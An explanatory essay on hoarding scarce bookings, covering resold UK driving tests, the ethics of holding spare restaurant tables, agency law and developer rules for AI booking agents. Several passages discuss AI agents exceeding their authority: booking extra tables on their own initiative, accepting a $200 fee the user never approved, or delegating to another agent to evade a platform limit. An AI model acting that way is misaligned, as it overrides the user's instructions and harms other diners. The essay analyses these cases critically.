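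The DVSA allowed only one booking at a time for each learner's licence number, but it didn't check who was making the booking. Resellers got around the limit by using the licence numbers of real learners, sometimes without their knowledge, to hold places for sale. Driving instructors could also swap two learners' tests to put forward whoever was more ready. A reseller with access to an instructor's account could make the same swap to give a customer the better date. This was even easier than the visa resellers' method because the place never went back online.

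The number of swapped driving tests rose from 39,000 in 2019 to 327,000 in 2024, when they made up 17% of all tests. Some were ordinary swaps by instructors, but some learners had more than 100 swaps in their name. In a DVSA consultation, 31% of the 21,656 people who answered a question about resellers said they had used one. People who had trouble were probably more likely to respond, so the share among all learners may be lower.

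Traffic also strained the booking site. By September 2025, it was receiving about 50 million requests a day, five times as many as a year earlier and more than 9,000 for every test the DVSA provides. When the agency introduced an important defence against bots, the bots' developers got past it within a day.

### Did hoarding cause the long waits?

The average wait for a driving test rose from about five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025, but hoarding was probably not the main cause. The DVSA estimates that the pandemic prevented 1.1 million tests. In 2024–25, 43% more people passed the theory test, which comes before the driving test, than in 2019–20. The agency had only 83 more examiners in September 2025 than in February 2021. Another learner still takes a resold test, so resale doesn't by itself reduce the number of tests.

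In 2024–25, learners missed 52,054 driving tests and cancelled another 84,901. The DVSA can't tell how many of the cancelled places other learners took. Even if all of these had been surplus bookings that nobody else used, they would add up to less than four weeks' worth of tests. Losing that many every year would matter, but many of these learners must have been ill or not ready.

The official waiting time is also a poor measure of how long learners wait. It is the number of weeks until the first week in which at least 10% of places are still free, and the booking system only goes up to 24 weeks ahead. In September 2025, 70% of the main test centres were at that limit. The National Audit Office pointed out that if the DVSA let people book only 18 weeks ahead, the average official wait would fall to 18 weeks without anybody getting a test sooner.

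### Learners who booked just in case

Learners also made speculative bookings. Some booked a test before their first driving lesson, hoping to be ready in time. Others booked at any test centre with a free place, planning to move the test closer to home later. In September 2025, the average learner with a test booked in Inverness, in the north of Scotland, lived 133 kilometres away. In Launceston, in the southwest of England, the average was 89 kilometres, compared with 13 at West Wickham in London. Some of these learners were students living near the test centre, but many probably never meant to take the test there. Local learners couldn't book those places until the tests were moved.

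These learners weren't trying to make money, and each held only one test, so a limit of one booking per person doesn't prevent speculative booking. It seems unfair to blame the learners much, because someone who books only once they are ready may have to pay for another five months of lessons to stay in practice. The DVSA considers early booking a symptom of long waits rather than their cause, although each early booking makes it harder for the next learner to hold off booking until they are ready.

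Early booking doesn't seem to have led many more people to take the test before they were ready. The pass rate in 2024–25 was 49%, about the same as the average over the previous decade. Many learners who weren't ready presumably moved their tests, which they could do up to six times.

### The new rules

The DVSA first tried to limit swaps. In 2025 it capped them at 30 per test, then lowered the cap to ten in July. It also closed 880 business accounts between January and September. People still swapped 16% of tests in those months, a share barely lower than the year before.

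The government then made much larger changes, described in DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026). From 31 March 2026, learners could change a booking only twice. On 12 May, it became illegal for anyone else, including an instructor, to book a learner's test. From 9 June, learners could move a test only to one of the three nearest centres, so booking in Inverness from London became much less useful.

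Learners can get around the limit of two changes by cancelling and booking again. DVSA confirmed in *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026) that the new booking comes with two more changes. Most people would be worse off doing this, because they would give up their place and start looking again with months to wait. It would be more worthwhile for a learner whose software could catch a newly released place within seconds.

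It is unclear whether a learner may use an AI agent to book a driving test. The official guidance *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026* requires the person booking to confirm that they are the learner who will take the test, which plainly rules out a reseller. A learner who tells Muse which button to press could argue that they are making the booking themselves, but the ban on booking services also covers companies that search for cancellations on a learner's behalf.

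So far, there is little sign that the rules have shortened the wait. It was 21.2 weeks in January 2026, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter to the Minister for Roads, Department for Transport* (2026). In August, about three months after the ban, the Centre for Social Justice's *Twenty one-week driving test backlog locks NEETs out of a job* still put it at 21 weeks. Jervis's *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks* reported that it had dropped below 20 by October.

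The October improvement may have come more from extra tests than from the new rules. Examiners carried out about 2.16 million tests in the year before Jervis's report, compared with 1.84 million in 2024–25. The rules could still have helped learners in ways the waiting time doesn't measure, for example by reducing the number who pay £500. To find out, the DVSA could repeat its survey question about resellers and check whether learners now book closer to home.

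## Is it wrong to hold places one does not mean to use?

The learners who booked a driving test before their first lesson mostly meant to take it, or at least to swap it for one nearer home. The couple with three tables on Friday know from the start that they will use only one. They may cancel the other two in good time and break no restaurant's rules. Many people would still object, and they could give at least three reasons: the couple have misled the restaurants, they have done something that would cause trouble if everyone did it, and they have taken more than their share. A fact that answers one of these objections may not answer the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

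### Does a booking mislead the restaurant?

The argument from sincerity has four steps:

1. A person who books a table gives the restaurant to understand that they intend to come.
2. A person who books three tables for one dinner does not intend to use all three.
3. They therefore create a false impression, and the restaurants will plan around it.
4. It is wrong to do that without a good reason.

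Rabbi Reuben Ibragimov of New York gave a religious version of this in YeahThatsKosher's *Double-Booked*, an article about travellers who book several kosher restaurants for the same evening. He classed the practice as *geneivat da'at*, literally "stealing someone's mind", the term in Jewish law for deceiving people through false impressions.

American law supports the first step. Courts treat a promise as a commitment and also as a statement of what the person currently intends, so someone who promises something without intending to do it can be liable for fraud. A free restaurant booking may not be a contract, but the account of what promises communicate in *New Rules for Promissory Fraud* (Ayres and Klass, 2006) is useful outside court too.

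Their account also contains the best objection to the argument. They think a promise normally implies an intention to perform, but that an industry's customs or the dealings between two parties can cancel that implication. Restaurants that allow free cancellation until Friday afternoon know that plans change. On this view, customers who book are telling the restaurant only that they may come, so the couple says nothing false by making three bookings.

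But restaurants let customers cancel in case their plans change, which doesn't mean they expect customers to book without a plan. In Bloom Intelligence's data, customers kept about 81% of their bookings, so a restaurant has good reason to expect that a typical booking will be kept. Ayres and Klass suggest that, unless there is evidence of a different understanding, a stated intention should imply at least a 50% chance of being carried out. A couple who will eat only one dinner can't meet that standard at three restaurants, because the three chances can't add up to more than 100%. In the earlier example, where each restaurant had a 0.6 chance of suiting the user, only the first choice meets it, because the user ends up at the second 24% of the time.

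The reason for a possible cancellation also matters. Ayres and Klass find it more acceptable to make a promise one will keep unless something bad happens, such as a rise in costs, than a promise one will keep unless a better offer turns up. A couple who will keep their booking unless the babysitter falls ill have an ordinary intention to come, unlike a couple who are still choosing and will cancel if they prefer another restaurant.

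Cancelling on time prevents much of the harm, but it doesn't make the original impression true, since Ayres and Klass judge a statement of intention by the facts when the person made the promise. In an earlier article, *Promissory Fraud Without Breach* (2004), Klass and Ayres asked whether someone could commit this kind of fraud without breaking a contract. The couple's cancelled tables raise the moral version of that question. If the restaurant refills a table within the hour, the couple were still insincere when they booked it, but the restaurant has little to complain about.

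The sincerity argument covers two kinds of hold badly. In the first, Mia Sato never meant to buy the items that Muse kept in a cart at The RealReal. But shoppers often put things in online carts without having decided to buy, so she probably gave the shop no false impression. In the second, an agent books an extra table on its own initiative. Ayres and Klass point out that someone who makes a promise for another person can be mistaken about what that person intends. The user may not know about the extra booking, so the restaurant is misled although nobody meant to mislead it.

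The simplest way to meet the objection is to tell the restaurant. Most booking forms have a box for special requests, where an agent could write that the couple are holding two other tables and will decide by Wednesday. A restaurant that accepts this has no grounds to feel deceived. Many would presumably refuse, which suggests that they take an ordinary booking to be a firmer commitment.

### What if everyone held three tables?

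According to the argument from universalization, an act is wrong if things would go badly once everyone felt free to do it. If everyone felt free to hold three tables, restaurants would turn people away while tables stood empty. On this view, it is therefore wrong for any one couple to hold three tables, even if their spare tables harm nobody. Versions of this idea appear in the work of Immanuel Kant and several later philosophers.

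In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) tested whether ordinary people judge an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. This differs from asking what would happen if everyone did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but it is harmless for everyone to feel free to become one, because most people don't want to.

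The experiments used what Levine and colleagues call *threshold problems*, in which a few people can do something harmlessly but many people doing it hurts everyone. In the main story, 20 people on holiday fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three use it, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. One of them, John, wants to use the hook. He has asked all the others and knows that none of them will use it.

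Some participants read that the others had no interest in the hook. The rest read that all 19 would like to use it but had decided not to out of concern for the fish. John's fishing does no damage in either version. Yet across this story and four similar ones, about things like mushrooms and clams, 76% of participants found the behavior acceptable when nobody else was interested, and only 44% did when everyone was.

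Levine and colleagues also tested whether participants were simply copying the other holidaymakers' disapproval. In this version, all the others wanted the hook but refused it out of loyalty to traditional fishing. Their attitudes were the same whether or not the lake had a limit, yet 51% of participants accepted John's action when they read that it had one, compared with 93% when they read that it had none.

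In another version of the scenario, John runs a tour boat. A new motor oil would raise his profits however many people used it, but heavy use would kill the fish that others depend on. Participants still judged him by how many others were interested in using the oil. About 71% found it acceptable for him to use it when few were interested, and 42% when many were. This suggests that most people would not excuse a diner for hoarding reservations just because the diner's fast agent would still find a table if everyone hoarded.

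Levine and colleagues estimate that only about a third of participants were universalizing, and even a popular way of judging could be mistaken. When they asked each person about several different numbers of interested fishers, 55% accepted John's action every time, 18% rejected it every time, and 27% changed their answer, mostly where the number exceeded what the lake could sustain. They also excluded many people for failing control questions, including 394 of 1,000 in the first fishing experiment and half of the 700 in the one with varying numbers.

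Suppose a town has 60 tables and only 45 parties want one on a given evening. The first 15 surplus holds still leave a table for everybody, but the sixteenth leaves someone without one. A single couple holding two spare tables therefore harms nobody. By the logic of universalization, they are still in the wrong if enough other couples would like to do the same. Eight couples in all would be enough, since together they would hold 16 spare tables.

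On a busy Friday, when more parties want tables than there are tables, there is no such safe range. Each surplus hold keeps somebody out, at least until the couple cancel. Levine and colleagues call this an *aggregation problem* and give the example of littering, where each piece of litter adds to the mess. The couple's own hold does harm, so there is no need to ask "what if everyone did that?" A lone hoarder's defence that one spare table makes no difference can therefore work only on a fairly quiet night when few others would want to hold one.

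The best objection is that the same act can be described by different rules. When John uses the hook on 17 July, his rule could be that everyone may use it, or that everyone may use it on 17 July. Levine and colleagues leave this problem open. The couple could say that their rule is to hold three tables and release two by Wednesday. If everyone in the earlier 60-table town followed that rule, diners would still use 56 tables if each released table had a 0.9 chance of being refilled, or 44 if the chance were 0.6. Some tables would be wasted, but booking would hardly collapse.

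This is a fair answer if the couple would keep to their rule when it became inconvenient. People easily invent exceptions for themselves, and nobody can check what rule a diner had in mind. An agent's rule is easier to check, because the user can write the Wednesday deadline into its instructions. The objection is therefore more useful for identifying which kinds of holding could be acceptable than for excusing hoarding.

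It is also hard to picture everyone ignoring a rule. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) built a simulated queue for water, asked people to judge characters who left their place to get water faster, and proposed that people combine universalization with the actual consequences. *How do People Universalize?*, which builds on that work, notes that it is complex to imagine everyone abandoning a queue, since each person's plan depends on what the others do. People who imagine everyone holding three tables may likewise forget that tables can be refilled, and picture something much worse than 44 full tables out of 60.

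AI agents change the answer because they change how many people want to hold spare tables. Once holding one takes almost no effort, a habit that was harmless among a few organised people could spread until a town's restaurants cannot absorb it. It could then become wrong for a couple who have always held a spare table, even though their own behaviour has not changed.

The argument applies most strongly to the companies that make agents, because a developer that makes spare bookings the default for 10 million accounts decides what all those agents do. A diner, by contrast, can truthfully reply that one couple's extra bookings won't make other people start hoarding.

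### Is it like taking several turns in a queue?

When a restaurant gives its tables to whoever books first, its customers are in effect queuing, and each is entitled to a turn. The couple have used three turns for one dinner, so the people behind them wait longer or get nothing. Taking other people's turns is unfair unless one has a reason those people could accept.

The couple could object that they didn't push in. They reached the front fairly, and a queue doesn't usually limit what one may ask for on arrival. A customer who buys a bakery's last three loaves may disappoint the next person but isn't cheating. That customer takes the bread home, though, while the couple are more like someone who asks the baker to keep all three loaves behind the counter until closing time, then buys one. The man in Bores's comparison, who chalks his name on several places in a line, is doing much the same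 thing, whether or not he sells the places.

Research on real queues gives some idea of what people consider unfair. In 1978, students of the psychologist Stanley Milgram pushed into 129 queues in New York, at railway stations, betting shops and elsewhere. They stepped between the third and fourth person and said, "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here." According to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, somebody objected, if only with a dirty look, about half the time, and people physically removed the intruder about 10% of the time. When two intruders came at once, people objected 91% of the time.

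Brintzenhofe (2023), in *Investigating Human Interaction through Mathematical Analysis*, went back to Milgram's surviving records and found that the person directly behind reacted to a single intruder in 8 of 22 trials (36%) and to two intruders in 87% of trials. People may mind losing two places much more than losing one, but time pressure may explain some of the difference. Most of the trials with two intruders took place in the ticket queues at Grand Central station, where people had trains to catch, while only about half of the trials with a single intruder took place in queues where time was similarly short.

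In a later experiment at Grand Central, by Bernd Schmitt and colleagues, an intruder either stepped into the line or appeared to be joining a friend already in it. Brintzenhofe reports that the person behind objected to the plain intruder in 37% of trials when nobody stood further back and in 60% when two others did. For the apparent friend, the figures were 10% and 13%. The person behind lost one place each time, so people seem to care a good deal about whether the newcomer has some claim to the place. A place saved for a friend resembles an ordinary reservation, since somebody is coming to use it. A surplus hold is more like saving places in three queues for one friend, which none of these experiments tested but would be useful to study.

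People can also object when they have lost nothing. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, asked fans about the overnight queues for places near the stage. According to The Psychologist, fans said they would be as upset by someone pushing in behind them as by someone pushing in ahead. The researchers thought this moral outrage was partly practical, because any breach could throw the whole queue into chaos. The fans were responding to imagined events and were devoted enough to queue overnight, so other customers might mind less.

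People strongly dislike queue-jumping, yet diners rarely protest about surplus bookings, perhaps partly because they can't see them. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2017) offers a psychological explanation for why strangers who will never meet again keep such good order in queues. Many people cooperate with those who cooperate, and punish those who don't more harshly than self-interest would suggest. To do that, they have to know who broke the rule. Even in a visible queue, PsyBlog reports, objections fell to 5% when two of Milgram's assistants stood between the intruder and the next real customer. Someone who opens a booking page and finds no tables can't tell whether the restaurant is full of diners or of spare bookings, so their silence shouldn't count as acceptance.

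Embarrassment also restrains people. Brintzenhofe mentions that some of Milgram's students felt sick just before pushing in to a queue. Phoning a restaurant to cancel a table one never really wanted is less unpleasant, but still a little awkward. An agent spares its user that conversation.

### What can the hoarder say in reply?

One defence is that the seller chose the terms. A restaurant that wants firmer bookings can ask for a deposit, and if it offers free cancellation, customers do it no wrong by accepting. This is convincing for a hotel that sells a cheaper non-refundable rate and a more expensive refundable one, since guests who choose the second pay for the right to change their minds. Restaurants are less free to charge for cancellations. One owner told Fine Dining Lovers that a cancellation fee is "a double-edged sword" because it may annoy customers and keep them from coming back.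 A public clinic may not be allowed to charge at all. The seller also can't consent on behalf of the customers it turns away. They accepted that people who booked earlier would get tables, but probably not that some of those people would take tables they didn't need.

The couple might also say that everybody does it. If everybody did, holding only one table would put them at a disadvantage and do little for anyone else, but most diners don't seem to hold spares. Even if every cancelled booking in Bloom Intelligence's data, 15% of the total, were a spare from someone holding three tables, only about 9% of diners would be doing it. The real share must be lower, because people also cancel when they are ill.

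The defence has some force where hoarding is common, since queue manners depend on other people keeping to them. If a line has turned into a crowd, someone who walks to the counter isn't taking advantage of anybody. But this only justifies doing what is necessary to get one's own turn, such as booking earlier than one would like, as many learner drivers did, and doesn't justify holding three places.

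The defence particular to agents is that they should be loyal to their users. An assistant that cared as much about every stranger's dinner as about its user's would be of little use, and people reasonably expect an agent to take their side. So if a user asks for the best available table, the agent should try to get it, even though someone else will then have a worse one.

Can loyalty also justify something that would be wrong for the user to do in person? In general it can't. A user who shouldn't mislead two restaurants over the phone doesn't gain the right to do so by asking a secretary to make the calls, and the secretary doesn't gain it by being loyal. Loyalty tells an agent whose interests to favour among the acts that are open to the user. It adds no new acts to the list. (What a user can legally authorise is a separate matter.)

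A defence lawyer may argue for the acquittal of a client the lawyer believes is guilty. This one-sided loyalty is acceptable largely because a prosecutor argues the other side and a judge keeps both within the rules. An agent that holds places for its user can't rely on the same justification, because nobody on a booking page represents the people who will try to book later.

When many people use the same agent, it is also unclear which user it should be loyal to. Suppose 100 parties want the town's 60 tables and all of them use the same agent. If it holds one table per party, each has a 60% chance of dinner before anyone knows who will book first. If it holds three per party, and restaurants refill 60% of the spare tables, the chance falls to 44%. The few parties who book early get a wider choice, but a user who didn't know their place in the order would probably prefer an agent that held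 one table for everybody. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes universalization as close to working out what everyone could agree to, and a limit of one table per party seems easy to agree to. A user who knows they are early may still want the agent to hold three.

### Hard cases

The seller's consent resolves the objection that the booking is insincere, but the displaced customer still has no table. For that customer, the important facts are how scarce places are, how long the hold lasts and how badly the holder needs it. The following cases are difficult because these facts support different conclusions.

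Many consulates want to see a hotel booking before they decide on a visa, so the traveller has to reserve a room without knowing whether the trip will happen. The booking is speculative but fairly innocent. The traveller wants to go and will cancel only if something goes wrong, and a hotel that offers a refundable rate has agreed to take that risk.

Holding a room one may not use becomes harder to defend if the traveller books several hotels for the same nights. In *Overlapping*, a discussion on the travel forum FlyerTalk, a business traveller who was 50–60% sure of a two- or three-week stay asked whether this was ethical. With one hotel, the chance of using the room meets Ayres and Klass's 50% standard. With two equally attractive hotels, the chance at each is only 25–30%. The uncertainty about the trip justifies the first booking, but the second only lets the traveller choose between hotels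 later. That may not matter much in a half-empty town, but it does during a trade fair, when other people need rooms.

Most people would sympathise with someone who finds a lump and books the first available appointment at each of two clinics. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) asked participants about people who cut in line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. Their reasons ranged from diabetes to a missing spoon, and one traveller's flight left in 20 minutes while another's left in three hours. Participants' judgements varied too much to be explained by a simple rule, such as letting anyone cut in who isn't asking for the main service. Customers may even tolerate queue-jumping without a manager telling them to. *Cutting in Line* works out when they would, using the example of bank customers who plead urgency. One plausible reason is that anybody may need the same favour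 another day.

But the other people in a clinic's queue may have lumps too. The case for a second appointment depends on its purpose. If it protects against a cancellation by the clinic, the benefit is small. If each clinic cancels 9.2% of its appointments, as English hospitals did in 2024–25, and the cancellations are independent, about 12 patients would each have to hold a spare for one of them to need it. The other 11 would have to release their spares in time for other patients to use them.

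Urgency therefore justifies a short hold much better than a long one. The patient could reasonably keep both appointments for an afternoon while finding out which clinic can do the necessary scan, then cancel the other. Keeping the later appointment until the morning of the earlier one is harder to justify, and keeping it until after the earlier one, in case the first doctor is unfriendly, is ordinary hoarding. If an agent can phone both clinics the same day, the patient has little need to wait before choosing.

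A wheelchair user may find that only three restaurants in town have a step-free entrance and a usable toilet. If the chosen one turns out to have a broken lift, the user can't just go next door, so a spare booking is worth far more to them than to the Friday couple. The restaurants are also partly responsible if their websites give poor information about access.

However, if the agent holds an accessible table at all three, the displaced customer may well be another wheelchair user with the same problem. Similarly, YeahThatsKosher described resorts where only a few kosher restaurants serve large crowds in the school holidays, so a family with two bookings may be shutting out another that can't eat elsewhere either. Needing a place more than other people do is a good reason to hold a second one, but here the other people have the same need. It makes sense for the agent to hold two tables while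 it asks the first restaurant about the lift, and to cancel the second once it has a clear answer.

A restaurant that overbooks has a weaker complaint when a customer makes bookings they don't sincerely mean to keep. It treats its own bookings as forecasts and has already allowed for some people not coming. The customer could also say that a second booking is insurance in case the restaurant turns them away.

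That insurance is out of proportion to the risk, since fewer than one guest in 100 arrives to find no table in the earlier example of a large restaurant that overbooks sensibly. Surplus holds are also unfair to other guests, because they make overbooking less accurate, and a guest who is refused as a result may have made only one booking. The restaurant's conduct gives customers a reason to feel less guilty towards the restaurant, but not towards each other.

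When a restaurant has 20 free tables on a quiet Monday, a surplus hold deprives no one of a table. If the rest of the town is just as quiet, the hold would probably pass the universalization test as well. It is still slightly insincere and may waste some food, but the couple can deal with both problems by cancelling before the kitchen starts work.

Even so, the claim that the table would have been empty anyway is a weaker defence of surplus holds than it first appears. If a table will still be free on Monday evening, the couple gain almost nothing by reserving it on Friday, because they could book it when they decide. A hold is valuable to them mainly when someone else might take the table, and in that case it may keep someone out. The couple usually can't tell in advance which kind of evening it will be, but an agent can check the booking page every hour and release the spare table while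 a few others are still free. The couple would then lose their spare just as it became valuable, so their willingness to give the agent that instruction is a fair test of whether they believed the table would be empty.

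## Which commitments may an agent make for its user?

A user who sees nothing wrong with holding three tables may still not want an agent to do it in their name. All three bookings carry the user's phone number, and if something goes wrong, the restaurants will charge or ban the user. So what the user has authorized also matters. Courts had rules about authorization long before AI, for cases such as an employee who orders too much stock or a broker who accepts too low an offer.

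### What does "whatever it takes" authorize?

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarized the American rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Courts often follow the Restatement, although it isn't a statute.

An agent has *actual authority* to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the user (the principal) has said or done, "that the principal wishes the agent so to act". Some of this authority is express, as when the user types "book Luigi's for two at 7:30". The rest is *implied authority*, which covers whatever is necessary or incidental to the user's aim. For example, an agent booking Luigi's can give the restaurant the user's name and phone number, although the user mentioned neither.

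Suppose the user types "get me a table on Friday, whatever it takes". This clearly authorizes one booking. It also implies that the agent may put in a lot of effort, such as checking 20 restaurants, phoning several of them and trying again at midnight when new tables appear.

Three bookings are harder to justify. The user asked for "a table", so the agent doesn't need two more once it has one. The test is what a reasonable agent would think the user wants, and most people who tell an agent to do whatever it takes to get a table probably want to know where they are eating. One could argue that the instruction calls for a spare in case a booking falls through. That argument would be stronger if the user had complained last month that the agent had no backup when a restaurant lost their booking.

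An agent can also end up with extra tables because restaurants are slow to reply. If it emails three of them and each takes a day to answer, all three may say yes. Sending the emails seems to be part of the task of finding a table, as long as the agent withdraws the other requests once one restaurant accepts.

A $200 cancellation fee is harder to judge. "Whatever it takes" could mean money as well as effort, and someone planning to propose on Friday might gladly risk $200. For an ordinary dinner, the fee is more than the average bill in Bloom Intelligence's data. A human assistant would usually check before accepting it, and an agent can message the user in a second.

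If the table is likely to disappear before the user replies, whether the agent may book it depends more on the cancellation terms. If cancelling is free until Thursday, the agent could reasonably book on Tuesday, ask the user immediately and cancel if the user says no. If the fee applies from the moment of booking, the agent can't undo a wrong guess without the user paying the fee.

Three bookings with a $200 fee each would be much worse, because the couple can use only one table and would owe $400 unless the agent cancelled the other two in time. A request for a table probably doesn't give the agent permission to take that risk.

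*Apparent authority* protects a restaurant that reasonably believes the agent may act for the user, if that belief can be traced to something the user said or did. An automated voice can't create this authority just by announcing that it has permission. But a user who gives an agent the password to a restaurant account with a saved card gives the restaurant good reason to treat bookings from that account as genuine.

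The user may therefore be liable for bookings they never wanted. Suppose they told the agent to hold only one table, and it held tables at three restaurants. The agent had no actual authority for the second and third bookings, but those restaurants didn't know about the limit, and each saw a normal booking. Either could argue that the user must pay its no-show fee.

This doctrine works best when the restaurant knows it is dealing with an agent. If the agent fills in an ordinary web form, the restaurant thinks it is dealing with the user, and a court might simply ask whether the booking counts as the user's own act.

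A user can also approve a booking afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. If the user learns about the $200 fee and decides to keep the table, the law treats the booking as authorized from the start, so they must also accept the fee. Ratification requires knowing the important facts, so the Instinct user who reported an unauthorized $200 booking did not ratify it if they first learned of it when the charge arrived.

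### Can a program be an agent in law?

Strictly speaking, Muse has no authority. In a comment to the Restatement, the American Law Institute took the view that a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense, but is an instrument of the person who uses it. A program can't owe anyone loyalty or pay damages, so a restaurant can't collect compensation from it as it might from a human agent who booked a table by claiming authority they didn't have.

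American law lets programs make contracts for the people who use them. The main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every state has adopted. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did or read the terms. A program and a person can also form one, which covers an agent that phones a restaurant and talks to a human host. New York, the main exception, has its own statute, but the federal E-Sign Act also applies there. That Act upholds contracts made through "electronic agents" if the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

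Under Section 14, a contract can be formed even if no human agreed to the deal, but the section doesn't settle whether users are responsible for bookings they would never have wanted. Section 10 lets people undo some of their own mistakes in dealing with the other side's program, such as entering 11 guests instead of one on a form that gives no chance to correct it. It doesn't obviously help a user whose own agent made the error.

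Legal scholars have proposed several ways to fill this gap. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Chopra and White argued for applying agency law to programs. In the case of the $200 booking, if the agent is only a tool, the user probably owes the fee, just as they would if they had pressed the wrong button. If agency law applies, they owe it only if the agent had actual or apparent authority, or if they ratified the booking.

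In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) proposed judging programs by objective standards of behavior, because programs have no intentions for a court to examine. They would hold the people and companies behind the programs responsible. Under this proposal, a court considering the $200 booking would ask whether the developer took reasonable care in deciding when the agent asks for approval.

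Kolt (2025) was more doubtful about borrowing old solutions. *Governing AI Agents* explains that an AI agent, like a human one, may know more than the person it works for and may use its discretion badly. Employers deal with these problems through pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal, but these work less well on software that acts quickly and in ways that are hard to inspect. For example, a user can't use pay to discourage Muse from holding too many tables.

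These theories mostly determine who pays when a deal goes wrong. A free booking may not be a contract, and few restaurants would sue over a Friday afternoon cancellation. A customer who couldn't get a table because of the booking has no deal with anyone. Agency law therefore gives other diners very little protection, though it is a good guide to what the user wanted.

### Britain's regulator and Muse's terms

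The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, has been more concerned with what users understand. On 24 November 2026, the day Muse launched in Britain, the CMA (2026) confirmed that existing consumer law applies to personal agents. A supplier has to describe its agent accurately, explain the risks of giving it more autonomy, and make it easy for users to control. Its terms should not surprise users about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

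The CMA discussed Muse with Meta for several weeks before the launch, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) notes that the regulator gave no details of the changed clauses. It is therefore unclear whether they affect who pays for an unwanted booking. The CMA is still in talks with Meta and plans to review how Muse works in practice.

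The CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover for breaking consumer law, according to Ashurst's *Free agent?*, which discusses the guidance on AI agents that the CMA issued on 9 March 2026. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) explains, but it makes clear that businesses are responsible for their AI agents just as they are for human ones. If a restaurant's automated receptionist misleads a caller about the cancellation fee, the restaurant can't blame the software. The guidance doesn't settle whether a diner is responsible for Muse.

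The CMA also advised users to check when an agent needs their approval and whether a permission covers one task or continues afterwards. A user who doesn't check could approve one restaurant booking and unintentionally authorize later ones.

The statement also has implications for free bookings, though the CMA didn't spell them out. A user who hears that Muse asks before making a purchase might assume that it also asks before making a reservation. If it doesn't, Meta would arguably need to say so clearly, because the CMA expects companies to present their agents in a way that matches how the agents operate.

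But consumer law mainly covers how businesses treat their customers, and the diner who finds no table on Wednesday may never have used Muse. According to Business Quarter, the Information Commissioner's Office has emphasized Meta's duties over data about people who don't use the agent, so a non-user's phone number has some protection. Neither regulator has announced a similar protection for non-users' access to tables.

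The two offices belong to a forum of four regulators that also includes the Financial Conduct Authority and Ofcom, the communications regulator. On 16 November, the four sent ministers a joint letter, DRCF (2026), about their work on personal agents and what they expect from the companies that sell them.

### What developers tell their agents

The Model Spec sets out the rules OpenAI intends its models to follow. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) required the model and the user to agree on a *scope of autonomy* before a complex task. The scope covers which smaller goals the model may pursue, how much time and money it may spend, and when it must stop and ask.

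For example, a user might tell an assistant to book an entire business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before it starts, the assistant sets out its plan: flights, three nights at a hotel near Canary Wharf, airport transfers, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. The user can then correct any of this. The plan includes only one hotel, so the assistant would exceed its scope if it held rooms at three hotels without asking the user first.

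The same edition told the model to limit its side effects and to prefer actions that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption "to the user, as well as non-users". The mention of non-users is relevant to surplus holds, because a table held until Friday may cause no trouble for the user but can disrupt another couple's evening.

OpenAI also preferred actions that the model can reverse by itself over those the user has to reverse. Booking through ChatGPT does poorly by this standard, because the chatbot can make a reservation but not cancel it. An agent that uses a browser would do better on a site with a cancel button.

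Every scope was also supposed to have an expiry time, after which the model stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. This is generally sensible, but it could go wrong with reservations. If an agent books three tables on Tuesday and its permission expires on Thursday, nobody may be left to cancel the spares. The agent would need to cancel them before the deadline, or at least give the user a list of them.

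OpenAI replaced this edition on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company now organizes its guidance around five values because models increasingly face situations that their instructions don't address. One value, minimizing harm, includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another, care, includes attention to the people affected and to relevant social norms. If most diners consider it rude to book three restaurants for one dinner, the model has a reason not to do so by default.

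Another change probably makes it easier for users to insist. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the rule on side effects has moved from the "root" level, which users can't override, to the "user" level, which they can override with an explicit instruction. A user who types "hold three tables until Friday, I know it's inconsiderate" has probably given such an instruction. Mowshowitz regretted the change but also cited an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference.

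The new edition also tells the model not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. If a restaurant platform allows one table per person, an agent shouldn't use another agent to book a second table.

*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) described two further rules that bear on bookings. The model shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference. So if a user asked for three tables for a birthday last month, the agent shouldn't book three for every dinner. The model should also state its assumption or ask when an action is costly or the user's wishes are unclear. In OpenAI's example, an agent that pays bills automatically stops to check when a payee's bank details have changed. Booking a restaurant that has started charging a no-show fee since the user's last visit seems similar.

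Anthropic relies more on judgment. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the company asks the model to consider the interests of people it isn't working for. For example, in a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. This would mean Claude can try hard to get its user a table but shouldn't mislead the restaurant to do it. Anthropic's honesty standard covers false impressions as well as false statements, so whether Claude may silently hold three tables depends partly on whether a booking implies an intention to come.

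The constitution also suggests asking what policy one would want a wider class of agents to follow in the same situation. This resembles the universalization argument and suits a model with millions of users. But the constitution sets no limit on restaurant bookings, and reasonable readers could disagree about whether holding a second table for a day is inconsiderate.

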